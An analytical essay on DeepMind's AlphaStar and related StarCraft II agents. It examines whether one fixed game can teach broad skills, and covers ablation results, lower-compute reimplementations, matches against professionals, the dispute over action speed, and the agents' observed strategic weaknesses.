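If the range of skills an agent learns depends on what its environment contains, one sufficiently rich environment might be enough to teach a wide range. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximizing a single reward in a single complex world could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. They argue that general intelligence could arise in the same way, because an agent in a varied enough environment has to pursue many subgoals to achieve one goal.

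"Reward Is Enough" describes generalization within a single environment, whereas the usual account has an agent carry what it learned in one environment over to another. An animal that eats fruit stays in one environment but finds a new tree every day, and may also suffer an injury or a drought. It has to generalize from its past experience to its future, or it will eat less.

This is consistent with the equal-reward argument, which doesn't imply that StarCraft would be enough. The squirrel becomes good at many things because it meets many situations in which those skills affect its reward. Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as an example of one reward producing many abilities, such as opening play and balancing attack with defence, but these are all abilities at Go. DeepMind had to train AlphaZero on chess to get chess abilities. Silver and colleagues describe the games and robotics tasks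 researchers had used until then as much narrower than the environments animals face.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the hypothesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This is partly fair, because Silver and colleagues present the idea as a conjecture, give no guarantee about how fast an agent would learn, and admit that one could construct environments in which learning fails. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objected to using a single number as the reward. It argued that intelligence involves weighing conflicting objectives, which a single number may not capture, and that a powerful agent that maximized a single number would be more likely to cause harm. A richer environment would not solve this problem, but the problem matters little for AlphaStar, whose designers had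 a single goal.

Silver and Sutton, who helped write "Reward is enough", later distinguished more sharply between games and the real world. Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) lists StarCraft II, Go, poker and Dota 2 among the successes of an "era of simulation", but says that agents from that era never progressed from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many loosely defined ones. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years of acting in the real world, with rewards based on measured results such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam score. They also warn that any static procedure for generating training data will fall behind as the agent gets stronger, which is close to the view of Jiang and colleagues.

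Their proposal changes the environment but keeps much of AlphaStar's method. The agent could still learn by trial and error, use value functions and even pursue a single reward, provided that its environment is rich enough.

### Easy and hard paths to general intelligence

In an online debate in 2020, researchers named two opposing answers to the question of how rich an environment has to be. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that there are many environments in which general intelligence is a great advantage and ordinary training can reach it through a series of small improvements. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, and that even a large collection of tasks will usually produce narrow skills.

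A fixed environment might fail to produce a generally intelligent agent for two reasons, and either could apply to StarCraft. First, the general agent might not do much better than a specialist, because a StarCraft specialist may play just as well without knowing anything else. Second, the general agent might eventually do better but be too hard for training to find. An agent that is only partway to general intelligence might lose to the specialists, just as an agent that is still learning to use air units loses to one that has mastered ground units.

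The main evidence that paths to general intelligence are hard to find is the history of AI. Researchers expected chess, then Go, then StarCraft to require something like general intelligence, and each time a narrow program was enough. Human evolution proves that a path exists, since it produced general intelligence without anyone designing an environment for the purpose. It is much weaker evidence about how common such paths are, because only generally intelligent beings can ask the question, and they will always find that their ancestors' environment was sufficient, however rare such environments are.

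One reply in the debate was that environments were not holding the field back. A lack of good simulators had not been the obstacle in Go, there were still Atari games that agents couldn't play well, and OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on less than one full pass through its text. This is a good argument about skill at existing tasks, where better algorithms and more computing power plainly helped, but a weaker one about breadth. A better algorithm winning more games of Go doesn't show that any algorithm would learn to reason about other things by playing it. The hard-paths side gave a similar answer but conceded that it was less sure environments were already a bottleneck.

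GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for separately. In a bigger concession, the researcher who had proposed the hard paths hypothesis agreed that this was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

The concession seems right, but it does little to show that StarCraft could teach a broad range of skills. GPT-3 does have one simple objective, predicting text, much as a game-playing agent may be trained only to win. The text, though, includes arithmetic, recipes, arguments and computer code, and a model that handles more of these predicts better. GPT-3 is good evidence that people can get a broad model without designing an ingenious environment, but not that a single game has enough variety to produce one.

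### Which claims from 2022 are out of date

Jiang and colleagues described reinforcement learning as largely confined to toy simulations and very specialized applications, and language models as seeking generality without any exploration. Later work has made both descriptions outdated.

Silver and Sutton give the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then used reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof-checking system. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematical reasoning by rewarding it for results, without showing it how to solve each problem. Language models now explore in this sense, because they try out solutions and learn from which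 ones work.

Jiang and colleagues' hypothetical virtual assistant has also become real. By 2025, several companies had prototype agents that operated a computer through the same screen and controls people use.

AlphaProof also complicates the idea of a static environment, because the rules of a proof checker are as fixed as those of StarCraft but allow an unlimited supply of theorems from every branch of mathematics. An agent could therefore develop a much broader range of mathematical skills without anyone changing the rules, but it would still get no reward for learning skills outside mathematics, such as driving.

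The core of the 2022 argument still holds after these changes because it never depended on how good language models were. An agent's reward still depends only on the situations it meets, and a model that practises on a fixed set of mathematics problems is training in a static environment, even if it invents its own solutions. Silver and Sutton themselves say that language models have a wider range of skills than earlier game-playing agents because human data covers a huge diversity of tasks.

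DeepSeek's general recipe was similar to AlphaStar's. Both began with a network trained on human data and then improved it by reinforcement learning. But AlphaStar's human data came only from StarCraft II, so neither stage of its training gave it experience of anything else.

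## Experiments with parts of AlphaStar removed or rebuilt

AlphaStar combined imitation, reinforcement learning and a league, so its ladder rating doesn't measure how much each contributed. DeepMind investigated this by running ablations, in which researchers leave out or change one part of a system, retrain it and compare the results. Other groups later rebuilt the whole system with less computing power and learned which parts they couldn't simply copy.

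In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers measured how well their agents played StarCraft, usually on the map the agents had trained on, so a higher score doesn't show that an agent could do anything else.

### How DeepMind compared versions

Vinyals and colleagues ran these experiments in a much smaller setup than the full league. Every agent in the reinforcement learning comparisons played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, for 10 billion steps, about 5% of the steps each agent received in the full league, or a little over two days of training at the same speed. Except when comparing leagues, the researchers trained only main agents, which played half their games in self-play and half against past opponents chosen by PFSP.

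The researchers rated most versions against a fixed set of test opponents: 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league, plus 17 "validation agents" that each followed a hand-picked human strategy, such as a cannon rush. The Elo scale is set so that a program that never acts is rated 0. The game's "very easy" bot is rated 418 and its "elite" bot 603.

Each rating is based on 11,000 games, enough to measure a given agent precisely. But Vinyals and colleagues report only one rating per version and don't show how much it would change if they trained that version again, so a gap of 20 points is weak evidence that one version is better. The short training is a bigger limitation, because a part that hardly matters after two days might matter a great deal after 44 days, when an agent has had more time to forget old strategies.

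### Self-play, past opponents and exploiters

One set of experiments changed only how a main agent's opponents were chosen.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Worst win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| The current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
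| Half plain self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

For the last column, Vinyals and colleagues took the agent's win rate against whichever past version beat it most often, and averaged this over training. The plain self-play agent typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its predecessors. Its Elo rating barely reflects this, because a 21-point gap predicts a win rate of only about 51% for the higher-rated agent.

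Plain self-play still made progress despite its cycling. It finished 376 points above fictitious self-play, probably because fictitious self-play plays so many games against weak old opponents. In StarCraft, plain self-play seems to learn quickly but forget a lot, and adding PFSP reduces the forgetting without slowing the learning. All four versions used human data, which may have prevented worse cycling by keeping the agents close to a range of human strategies.

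Exploiters made a larger difference to the ratings. Main agents trained without them reached 1,540, those trained with main exploiters reached 1,693, and those trained with both kinds of exploiter reached 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, agents trained with both kinds would beat those trained without exploiters in about two games out of three.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, using a measure called relative population performance. Let *M* be a table of the probabilities that each player in league A beats each player in league B. Each league picks the mixture of its own players that does best when the other league does the same, and the measure is league A's resulting win rate:

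RPP = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ,

where *p* and *q* are the two equilibrium mixtures. Suppose league A has a rock player and a paper player, league B has a rock player and a scissors player, and a draw counts as half a win. League A should use rock two-thirds of the time, and so should league B. League A then scores 67%. Adding a hundred hopeless players to league A would ruin its average win rate but leave this figure unchanged, because the mixture would never use them.

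The figure was 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues don't name the opposing league, so the increase is more informative than the exact values. Some of the increase is automatic, since a league with more specialists has more players to choose from. The Elo results are better evidence that exploiters improved the main agent itself.

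Even those results may somewhat overstate how much the exploiters helped. Twenty of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters, much like the ones the highest-rated main agent had practised against. The comparison also doesn't show what main agents could have done with the extra computing power used to train the exploiters.

### Training without human data

Human data made the largest difference. AlphaStar used it to set its starting weights, to penalize departures from human-like play, and to sample the strategies *z*.

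| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and *z* | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent finished well below the "very easy" bot. This agrees with the 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues that introduced StarCraft II as a testbed. Their reinforcement learning agents reached novice level in small practice scenarios but made no significant progress in the full game.

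More surprisingly, the third row shows that starting from the imitation weights and then training on wins and losses added only 84 points to imitation. The penalty added another 380, so a good starting point was not enough without something to keep the agent from abandoning what it had copied. This would be expected if agents tend to drop strategies, such as building air units, before learning to use them well.

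Self-play alone therefore did not produce AlphaStar's skill. With the same game and the same way of choosing opponents, agents' final ratings ranged from 149 to 1,540 depending on how they used human data. Imitation alone wasn't enough either, since adding reinforcement learning with all three uses of human data raised the rating by about 600 points. The agent trained without human data made very little progress in 10 billion steps, but this doesn't prove that human data would be necessary with any amount of training.

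The rules were identical in every row, so the fixed game can't explain why the weakest of these agents were weak.

### A looser action limit made agents worse

AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 actions in five seconds. Halving this limit made almost no difference to the rating (1,536), but cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it to 1,145. Loosening the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411 when it was doubled and 1,392 when it was removed, although one would expect faster agents to be stronger.

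Any policy that obeys a strict limit is still available under a looser one, so the best possible play can't have got worse. The training must have found a worse policy, which makes this a clear example of a drop in skill caused by the training method and not by the game. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining their control of individual units and less on learning varied strategies. They didn't test this explanation, and the faster agents might have caught up with more training.

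The details of the learning algorithm mattered too. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed mixture of ten early league exploiters, so that changes in the opponents would not affect the results. With V-trace alone, the agent won 49% of its games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding the upgoing update raised it to 82%. Removing the opponent's observations from the value function's input lowered the win rate to 22%. An agent can therefore fail badly even against fixed opponents because its value function is not accurate enough to identify which actions helped.

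DeepMind tested the network's components in Protoss agents trained only by imitation, which played against the elite bot. A basic network won none of its games. Letting the network set the delays between its actions raised the win rate to 7%. Then adding a pointer network for selecting units raised it to 36%, a transformer to 71%, and scatter connections to 87%. Because DeepMind added the parts one after another, each gain depends on which parts were already there, and the same is true of the gains from human data.

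### Records from the full league

Vinyals and colleagues also analysed the full 44-day league, using around 130 million games between its agents. The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races, with no sign that they had reached the best possible play.

A rating within the league could rise just because the agents were adapting to each other, so the 17 validation agents, which never joined the league, are a better check. Vinyals and colleagues counted a strategy as beaten if the main agents won more than 80 of 160 games against it, and the share of beaten strategies rose during training. (The caption of their chart reverses this, but the axis label and the main text agree.) However, the check only covers strategies that people already play, and the main agents had received human strategies during training, so it doesn't show how they would cope with new ones.

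The league's Nash equilibrium mixture consisted mostly of recent players. One main agent's 40th copy entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players had completely overtaken it. This suggests that the agents didn't forget much, since old players would otherwise have kept returning to the mixture. The rarity of cycles among main agents also suggests little forgetting. Unlike the main agents, the exploiters switched quickly between different kinds of army.

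### Rebuilding the league with less computing power

DeepMind's ablations removed parts from a working system, but the complete design did not always work for teams with less computing power.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races it learned to play | All three | Zerg | Terran | Protoss |
| Days of league training | 44 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Games at once | 16,000 per agent | 6,720 in total | 1,000 per agent | 2,400 per agent |
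| Human games imitated | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |

Tencent's *TStarBot-X* first used a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league showed little variety. This was partly because the exploiters had too little training time to catch up with the main agent after each reset to the imitation weights.

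The team therefore started some exploiters from six imitation agents that each specialized in a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent. The team also wrote six rules for the main agent by hand, such as preparing anti-air defences after seeing enemy aircraft, and added a penalty for departing from the agent's policy from about 12 hours earlier.

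The TStarBot-X team compared these changes in week-long runs. The new exploiters clearly made the main agent stronger, the rules helped slightly, and the new penalty helped a lot. The last result qualifies DeepMind's finding about human data, because how useful a human prior is depends on how good the imitation is. TStarBot-X's imitation agent was weaker than AlphaStar's and lost some games to players in the Platinum league, two leagues below Master. The team concluded that constantly pulling the main agent towards such a weak player would limit its progress.

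The final agents won 35 of 36 games against four Master and Grandmaster players. The two Master players lost all 24 of their games, but they were playing Zerg although they specialized in other races.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, describe a Terran agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. They also found plain self-play insufficient, and noticed that exploiters took longer and longer to train from the imitation weights. To address this, they used "agent branching", in which a new exploiter starts from the current main agent and receives rewards for following one human strategy. This helped with the reaper rush, an early attack that exploiters rewarded only for winning had struggled to discover and carry out well. After training against the improved exploiters, the main agent could defend against the rush even when human players used it.

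SCC beat two professional players 2–0 each in June 2020. In one match it used large numbers of Vikings, units that can switch between air and ground, in their landed form. People seldom do this, so training that starts from human games can still lead to unusual play. Some players then adopted the strategy. SCC had no explicit cap on its actions, and Huang and colleagues object that it acted much faster than people. Wang and colleagues describe its average of about 400 actions a minute as comparable to that of top players.

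Huang and colleagues trained their agent, ROA-Star, against the strategy-following exploiters already described. ROA-Star also had a network that predicted what the opponent was building, and the agent was rewarded for scouting that improved those predictions. They compared it with their own copy of AlphaStar, giving both the same computing power. After five days, the AlphaStar copy won 6% of its games against the rival main agent it beat least often. Versions with only some of the changes won 12–21%, and the full ROA-Star won 50%.

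After ten days, they tested both main agents against every player in the two leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its toughest opponent, while the AlphaStar copy won 70% on average and 1% against its toughest. This is good evidence that better exploiters and scouting help at this scale, but weaker evidence about DeepMind's league, which trained for far longer with more games.

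Judging by their own figures, Huang and colleagues seem to have saved less than the "orders of magnitude" they describe. Each ROA-Star agent processed about a fifth as many steps per second as an AlphaStar agent and ran about a seventh as many games at once. With four agents in training instead of twelve, the whole league ran a twentieth as many games at once.

Huang and colleagues also asked three professionals to play 20 games each against ROA-Star and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. It was ahead early in every series, so it must have lost most of the later games in the two draws. The researchers take the final scores as a sign that nobody found a strategy that reliably beat it. The decline suggests that the professionals found weaknesses, and that the agent was still some way from being unexploitable.

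All three teams changed how exploiters start or what they learn from. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, changed their reward instead. Their exploiter trains against a frozen main agent whose value estimates are available, so it can use those estimates as a hint:

*r*′ = *r* − αγ max*ₐ* Q(*s*′, *a*).

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ is the next position, Q is the main agent's estimate of its own prospects there, γ is the usual discount for later rewards, and α is a small weight. The exploiter loses reward for moves that lead to positions the main agent rates as good for itself. It gets this feedback at every step rather than at the end of the game.

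They tested the idea in the sword-fighting game For Honor, with one machine running the games and two GPUs. In 24 hours, the new exploiter succeeded against 11 successive main agents in each of three runs, while the alternatives succeeded against at most nine. The best main agent trained with it won 66–80% of its duels against the best main agents from the other setups. In a simple Atari boxing game, however, a reward for every punch landed worked better than the hint.

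The For Honor league used no human data. Its agents choose among only 36 actions, so they can find useful ones by chance far more easily than a StarCraft agent can. Human data may therefore matter so much to AlphaStar because StarCraft is hard to explore, rather than because leagues in general need it.

More recent StarCraft II research has used language models. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, is about using them to adjust an agent's policy during a game. The language models give the agent knowledge from outside StarCraft, which AlphaStar never had.

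### Learning only from recorded games

Agents in the rebuilt leagues all still played new games to train, but Mathieu and colleagues trained agents without any. These agents could learn from 1.4 million recorded human games and use reinforcement learning to improve on the play they copied.

Mathieu and colleagues' best agent reached 1,578 on a scale where a strong built-in bot has 1,000. On the same scale, AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation agents had 1,545 and its final agents had 2,968. The size of the gap to the final agents is imprecise because they won practically every game. They had also used several orders of magnitude more computing power. More recordings would probably not have closed the gap, since imitating only a tenth of the games gave almost the same win rate against the bot.

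Estimating how well human players do from each position, and using those estimates to improve on human play once, gave good results, but attempts to keep improving the policy failed. When the estimates were continually updated to match the improving policy, its win rate rose and then fell. When the policy was trained on the results of a search through possible moves, it collapsed onto a few actions that it overrated. An agent that plays new games would soon lose with such actions and correct the mistake, but an agent that learns only from recordings can't test them.

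### Changing the map and the opponent's race

Wang and colleagues ran the most relevant test of breadth. SCC's reinforcement learning consisted entirely of Terran-against-Terran games on the map Triton. They then tested the agent against all three races on Triton, Kairos Junction and Catalyst. SCC's imitation data had included all three races and Kairos Junction, but the agent had not trained on Catalyst at either stage. The table gives its win rates against the strongest built-in bot, which cheats by seeing the whole map and gathering resources faster.

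| Map | Opponent's race | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Terran | 29% | 100% |
| Triton | Protoss | 10% | 100% |
| Triton | Zerg | 11% | 99% |
| Kairos Junction | Terran | 38% | 100% |
| Kairos Junction | Protoss | 21% | 100% |
| Kairos Junction | Zerg | 23% | 96% |
| Catalyst | Terran | 19% | 99% |
| Catalyst | Protoss | 8% | 100% |
| Catalyst | Zerg | 9% | 96% |

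The agent improved greatly in eight settings it had never practised during reinforcement learning, which counts as transfer. Wang and colleagues conclude that it learned the essentials of StarCraft instead of memorizing one map and match-up. That seems right for basics such as running an economy and controlling an army, which differ little from map to map.

The bot is too weak to show whether SCC lost skill on new maps, because an agent that wins 96–100% of its games everywhere could get considerably worse without a noticeable change in its results. SCC played people only on Triton, and only Terran against Terran. Wins against a scripted opponent can also be misleading. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) examines a popular set of StarCraft combat exercises and finds that the default opponents vary too little, so agents learn to exploit their quirks instead of learning robust strategies. This is less of a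 concern for SCC, which had not trained against the built-in bots, but it was still tested only on versions of the same game, with the same Terran units and controls.

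## AlphaStar's matches against people

Strong human players are a harder test than the built-in bot that SCC beat on unfamiliar maps. AlphaStar played them in private matches in December 2018, in one live game in January 2019, in several hundred anonymous ladder games during 2019, and at a fan convention in November 2019.

### Ten wins and a loss

On 12 December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0. After another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, Catalyst, and AlphaStar did not have to move a camera to see what was happening.

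AlphaStar's win over MaNa is more impressive than its win over TLO. TLO is a Zerg professional, and Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported that he had prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss. He described his Protoss play as "not pro level". MaNa specializes in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

Both professionals were also new to playing AlphaStar, and they had little chance to adjust because they faced a different agent in every game. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz asked whether AlphaStar had out-thought its opponents or merely surprised them, for example by building far more Stalkers than people usually do. MaNa said afterwards that he had realized how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

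On the day of the announcement, MaNa played one more game, broadcast live, against a prototype that had to use a camera. He won it with harassing raids, which the agent handled badly. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, considers three explanations:

- The agent could not cope with the extra work of moving the camera.
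- It had trained for only seven days.
- All the agents had flaws that a good player could exploit, and by the sixth game MaNa had found one.

Korzekwa favours the camera and the short training as explanations for the prototype's loss. He points out that the agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype and lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. But the prototype trained against a league that already contained those stronger agents, and DeepMind rated it above 7,000 MMR on its internal leaderboard, almost as high as a new agent that had no camera. One game isn't enough to tell whether that rating was right. If it was, neither the camera nor the short training weakened the prototype much, and an exploitable flaw is a more likely explanation than Korzekwa allows. Otherwise, results within the league were a poor guide to results against people.

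### The dispute over speed

DeepMind attributed the ten wins to better decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Many StarCraft players objected that the averages were misleading. Professionals repeat commands and switch between groups of units when nothing is happening, which raises their count without affecting the game. TLO's figure was especially high because he used rapid-fire keys. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

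Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest five seconds in the second game came early, while MaNa was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, whereas AlphaStar's came in the middle of a battle. In 15 replays of professional matches, he found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he could not confirm that anyone had exceeded 450 without filler. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found it surprisingly hard to separate combat commands from everything else a player does at the same time.

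That makes the December matches rather weak evidence about strategy. The later version had to use a camera and obey a tighter limit on its actions. In the ladder games Korzekwa saw, it peaked at about 380 actions per minute, and the peak did not come during combat. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Wünsch recalled that before the limits the agents often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. He said their play became more varied soon after DeepMind tightened the limits. His account fits DeepMind's finding that agents trained under looser limits ended up with lower ratings.

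### Anonymous games on the ladder

In July 2019, Blizzard let players on the European ladder opt in to possibly facing AlphaStar, and most did. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents and the maps. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and received no information about who its opponents were.

DeepMind entered three versions of each race's agent, so AlphaStar played 360 ladder games in all.

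| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation only | 30 | 3,699 MMR on average, above 84% of ranked players |
| Middle | 27 days in the league | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% |

The final version won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Its ratings put it in Grandmaster, which holds the top 200 players in each region. BBC News' *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2* reported that DeepMind acknowledged 50 to 100 people on the ladder were still better.

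A rating based on only 30 games between fairly even opponents has a standard error of about 130 points by Blizzard's formula. The Protoss agent's 440-point lead over the Zerg agent is probably real, but its 227-point lead over the Terran agent could easily be luck. The Protoss agent's rating was close to Wünsch's 6,336, so it was roughly as strong on the ladder as a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0 when he was playing his weaker race.

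AlphaStar lost its anonymity after about 50 games with the middle version, when players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays from those accounts showed a player who never used control groups, the hotkeys people use to select a set of units. DeepMind stopped that part of the test and spread the final version's games over several accounts.

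Players who recognized AlphaStar could have tried unusual tactics against it or given up earlier, but there is no obvious sign that this distorted the final ratings. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's win rate varied with the rating gap much as Blizzard's formula predicts, as did the win rates of strong human players.

### Four maps out of seven

Blizzard changed the ladder's maps shortly before the tests. DeepMind did not retrain the agents and entered them only on the four of the seven maps they had trained on: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy.

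The ladder's rules allowed AlphaStar to avoid the new maps. Players must accept at least four maps and can turn down the rest, so anyone could have done the same. This does little to weaken the rating as a measure of AlphaStar's standing among ladder players.

The ladder games were a missed opportunity to study what an agent learns in a fixed game. Vinyals and colleagues report no test on unfamiliar maps, although DeepMind could have entered the same networks on the three new maps without retraining and compared the results. The ladder games don't support Rock Paper Shotgun's statement that this version could play "on any map".

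SCC's results on a new map suggest that AlphaStar would have kept the basics but might have lost some of its finer skill. An agent that lost 300 MMR points when it moved to a new map would still beat the built-in bots almost every time, but it would win only about 30% of its games against people it used to play evenly.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told BBC News that techniques like AlphaStar's depend on huge amounts of data from "very stable" situations. DeepMind's choice of maps fits his description, but a team that was short of time and expected only a small drop in performance would make the same choice. The game changed as well as the maps. AlphaStar imitated human games from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of StarCraft II, while the ladder ran version 4.9.3. Some people later argued online that Blizzard's regular updates would have made it too expensive to keep training AlphaStar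 towards the very top. Others replied, reasonably, that nobody outside DeepMind could be certain why the project stopped.

### Serral and the convention games

Two days after DeepMind published its ladder results, Blizzard let visitors play AlphaStar at its BlizzCon convention in Anaheim. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* described the program as nearly impossible to beat.

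The best-known visitor to play AlphaStar was Joona Sotala, a Finnish Zerg player known as Serral, who had won the 2018 world championship. The scientific paper doesn't cover these games, but according to spectators' accounts online, AlphaStar won four and lost one. It won three games with Protoss, its strongest race on the ladder, and one with Zerg. Two of the wins were very close.

AlphaStar did better than expected from the ladder ratings. But if it and Serral were evenly matched, it would do at least this well in about one series out of five, and Serral played without a warm-up on equipment that wasn't his own. Another experienced player at the event reportedly beat AlphaStar by seven games to three.

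AlphaStar played Terran in the game it lost to Serral. It built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, and it kept building them after Serral's late-game army started destroying them.

### What observers thought AlphaStar did badly

Several people who watched the ladder games had made similar complaints. Raza Sekha, one of Britain's leading professionals, told BBC News about a game in which AlphaStar's opponent built only air units. AlphaStar did not adapt, and lost. Sekha found this interesting because strange armies are more common among weaker players. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who works on StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

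*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) gives more examples from the Zerg agent's games against people. In one, AlphaStar was still defending with Queens almost 25 minutes into the game, although they do badly against its Terran opponent's many Liberators, aircraft that control an area of ground. In another, AlphaStar had a strong economy but kept producing Roaches against Immortals, which counter them. These examples show that AlphaStar sometimes failed to adapt, but not how often. The paper compares them with games in which its own language-model agent adapted well, but that agent was playing against a built-in bot.

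Building placement was another weak point. The Terran agent put supply depots in front of its base, as people do, and raised them when an attack came. Sometimes it left gaps, and enemy units ran through before it raised the depots. In one widely shared game, AlphaStar trapped its own new units by surrounding them with factories. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the factories and began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could leave. One reader traced the replay to the middle version, so the final agent might not have done this.

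Observers disagreed more about scouting. One critic complained early on that AlphaStar looked only at the opponent's army and never checked their buildings. The critic withdrew the claim after Wünsch and the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals gave examples on a StarCraft talk show of AlphaStar looking for particular buildings early in the game. Even so, they agreed that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other things, and that this limited its strategy.

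Poor scouting may explain why the Zerg agent had the lowest rating. A good Zerg player scouts the opponent and builds just enough to survive what is coming. According to a widely read online critique of AlphaStar, the league's Zerg agents never learned to do this well and settled on early attacks. The Terran and Protoss agents then had no strong late-game Zerg to practise against, so they did not learn how to beat one. The Terran agent's loss to Serral looks like an example. If this account is right, an autocurriculum can fail to teach a major strategy that the rules allow. Vinyals and colleagues break down the final ratings by the opponent's race, but about ten games per pairing are too few to confirm or refute the account.

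AlphaStar's unusual play was not always weak. Diego Schwimer, a professional who advised the team, told DeepMind that AlphaStar's style made him question how much of the game professionals had explored. The early version built more workers than a base needs so that it would have enough after a raid, which DeepMind described as a new strategy. But professionals seem to have decided that AlphaStar was wrong about this. A follower of the leading Korean tournament counted about a thousand games over the next two years and found no player using extra workers for that purpose.

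### Causal reasoning or a bigger network

The same online critic argued that these mistakes had a common cause. A person thinks, "If I attack now, they can counter-attack, so I'd better defend first." In the critic's view, AlphaStar has nothing that represents such a thought, so training makes the attack less common only after some agent in the league has tried the counter-attack and won with it. The critic therefore expected AlphaStar to have no good answer to strategies that never arose in the league, and to be bad at plans of the form "if I see this, I do that". The critic considered AlphaStar a major advance in reinforcement learning but saw little progress in it towards general intelligence.

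The main reply was that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, and a large enough network could learn it through training. AlphaStar's network uses only 55 million weights when it plays, while one AI researcher guessed that matching a human would take between a trillion and a quadrillion. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero. Its network plays Go at a professional level even without searching ahead, including in positions that never came up in training, and this is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

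The critic's side answered the Go example by pointing out that AlphaGo Zero searched ahead during training, so its network could learn from moves and replies that it had searched but never played. AlphaStar learned only from moves that people or its own agents had played, because StarCraft's hidden information and vast number of possible actions rule out that kind of search. The researcher agreed that search helped, but thought it made training perhaps ten times faster and did not change what the network could learn in principle.

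Both sides can explain these mistakes. A network without causal reasoning would trap its own units, but so might one that is too small or has not encountered the situation often enough. To help settle the question, researchers could change a single enemy building in a recorded position and check whether the agent's plans change sensibly. They could also train a much larger network in the same league.

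The closest evidence comes from ROA-Star, which was rewarded for useful scouting and did much better than a copy of AlphaStar. It also had different exploiters, so the improvement can't be attributed to scouting alone. Still, this kind of agent could improve its responses without a new way of representing causes or a network a thousand times larger. At least part of AlphaStar's trouble probably came from the rewards and opponents in its training.

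### Whether AlphaStar had reached a limit

AlphaStar had clearly not reached the limit of StarCraft. Leaving aside any imbalance between the races, a player at the game's equilibrium would at least break even against anybody, but dozens of people on one regional ladder were better than AlphaStar. They played by the same rules and on the same maps, so the fixed game did not hold AlphaStar back.

It isn't clear that AlphaStar had stopped improving when its training ended on day 44. The main agents' ratings in the league were still rising. On the ladder, AlphaStar went from the top 0.5% after 27 days of training to the top 0.15% after 44, or roughly from 450th place to 135th among 90,000 players. Because these results don't show a plateau, there is no need for the usual explanations of one, such as a stuck method or too small a network.

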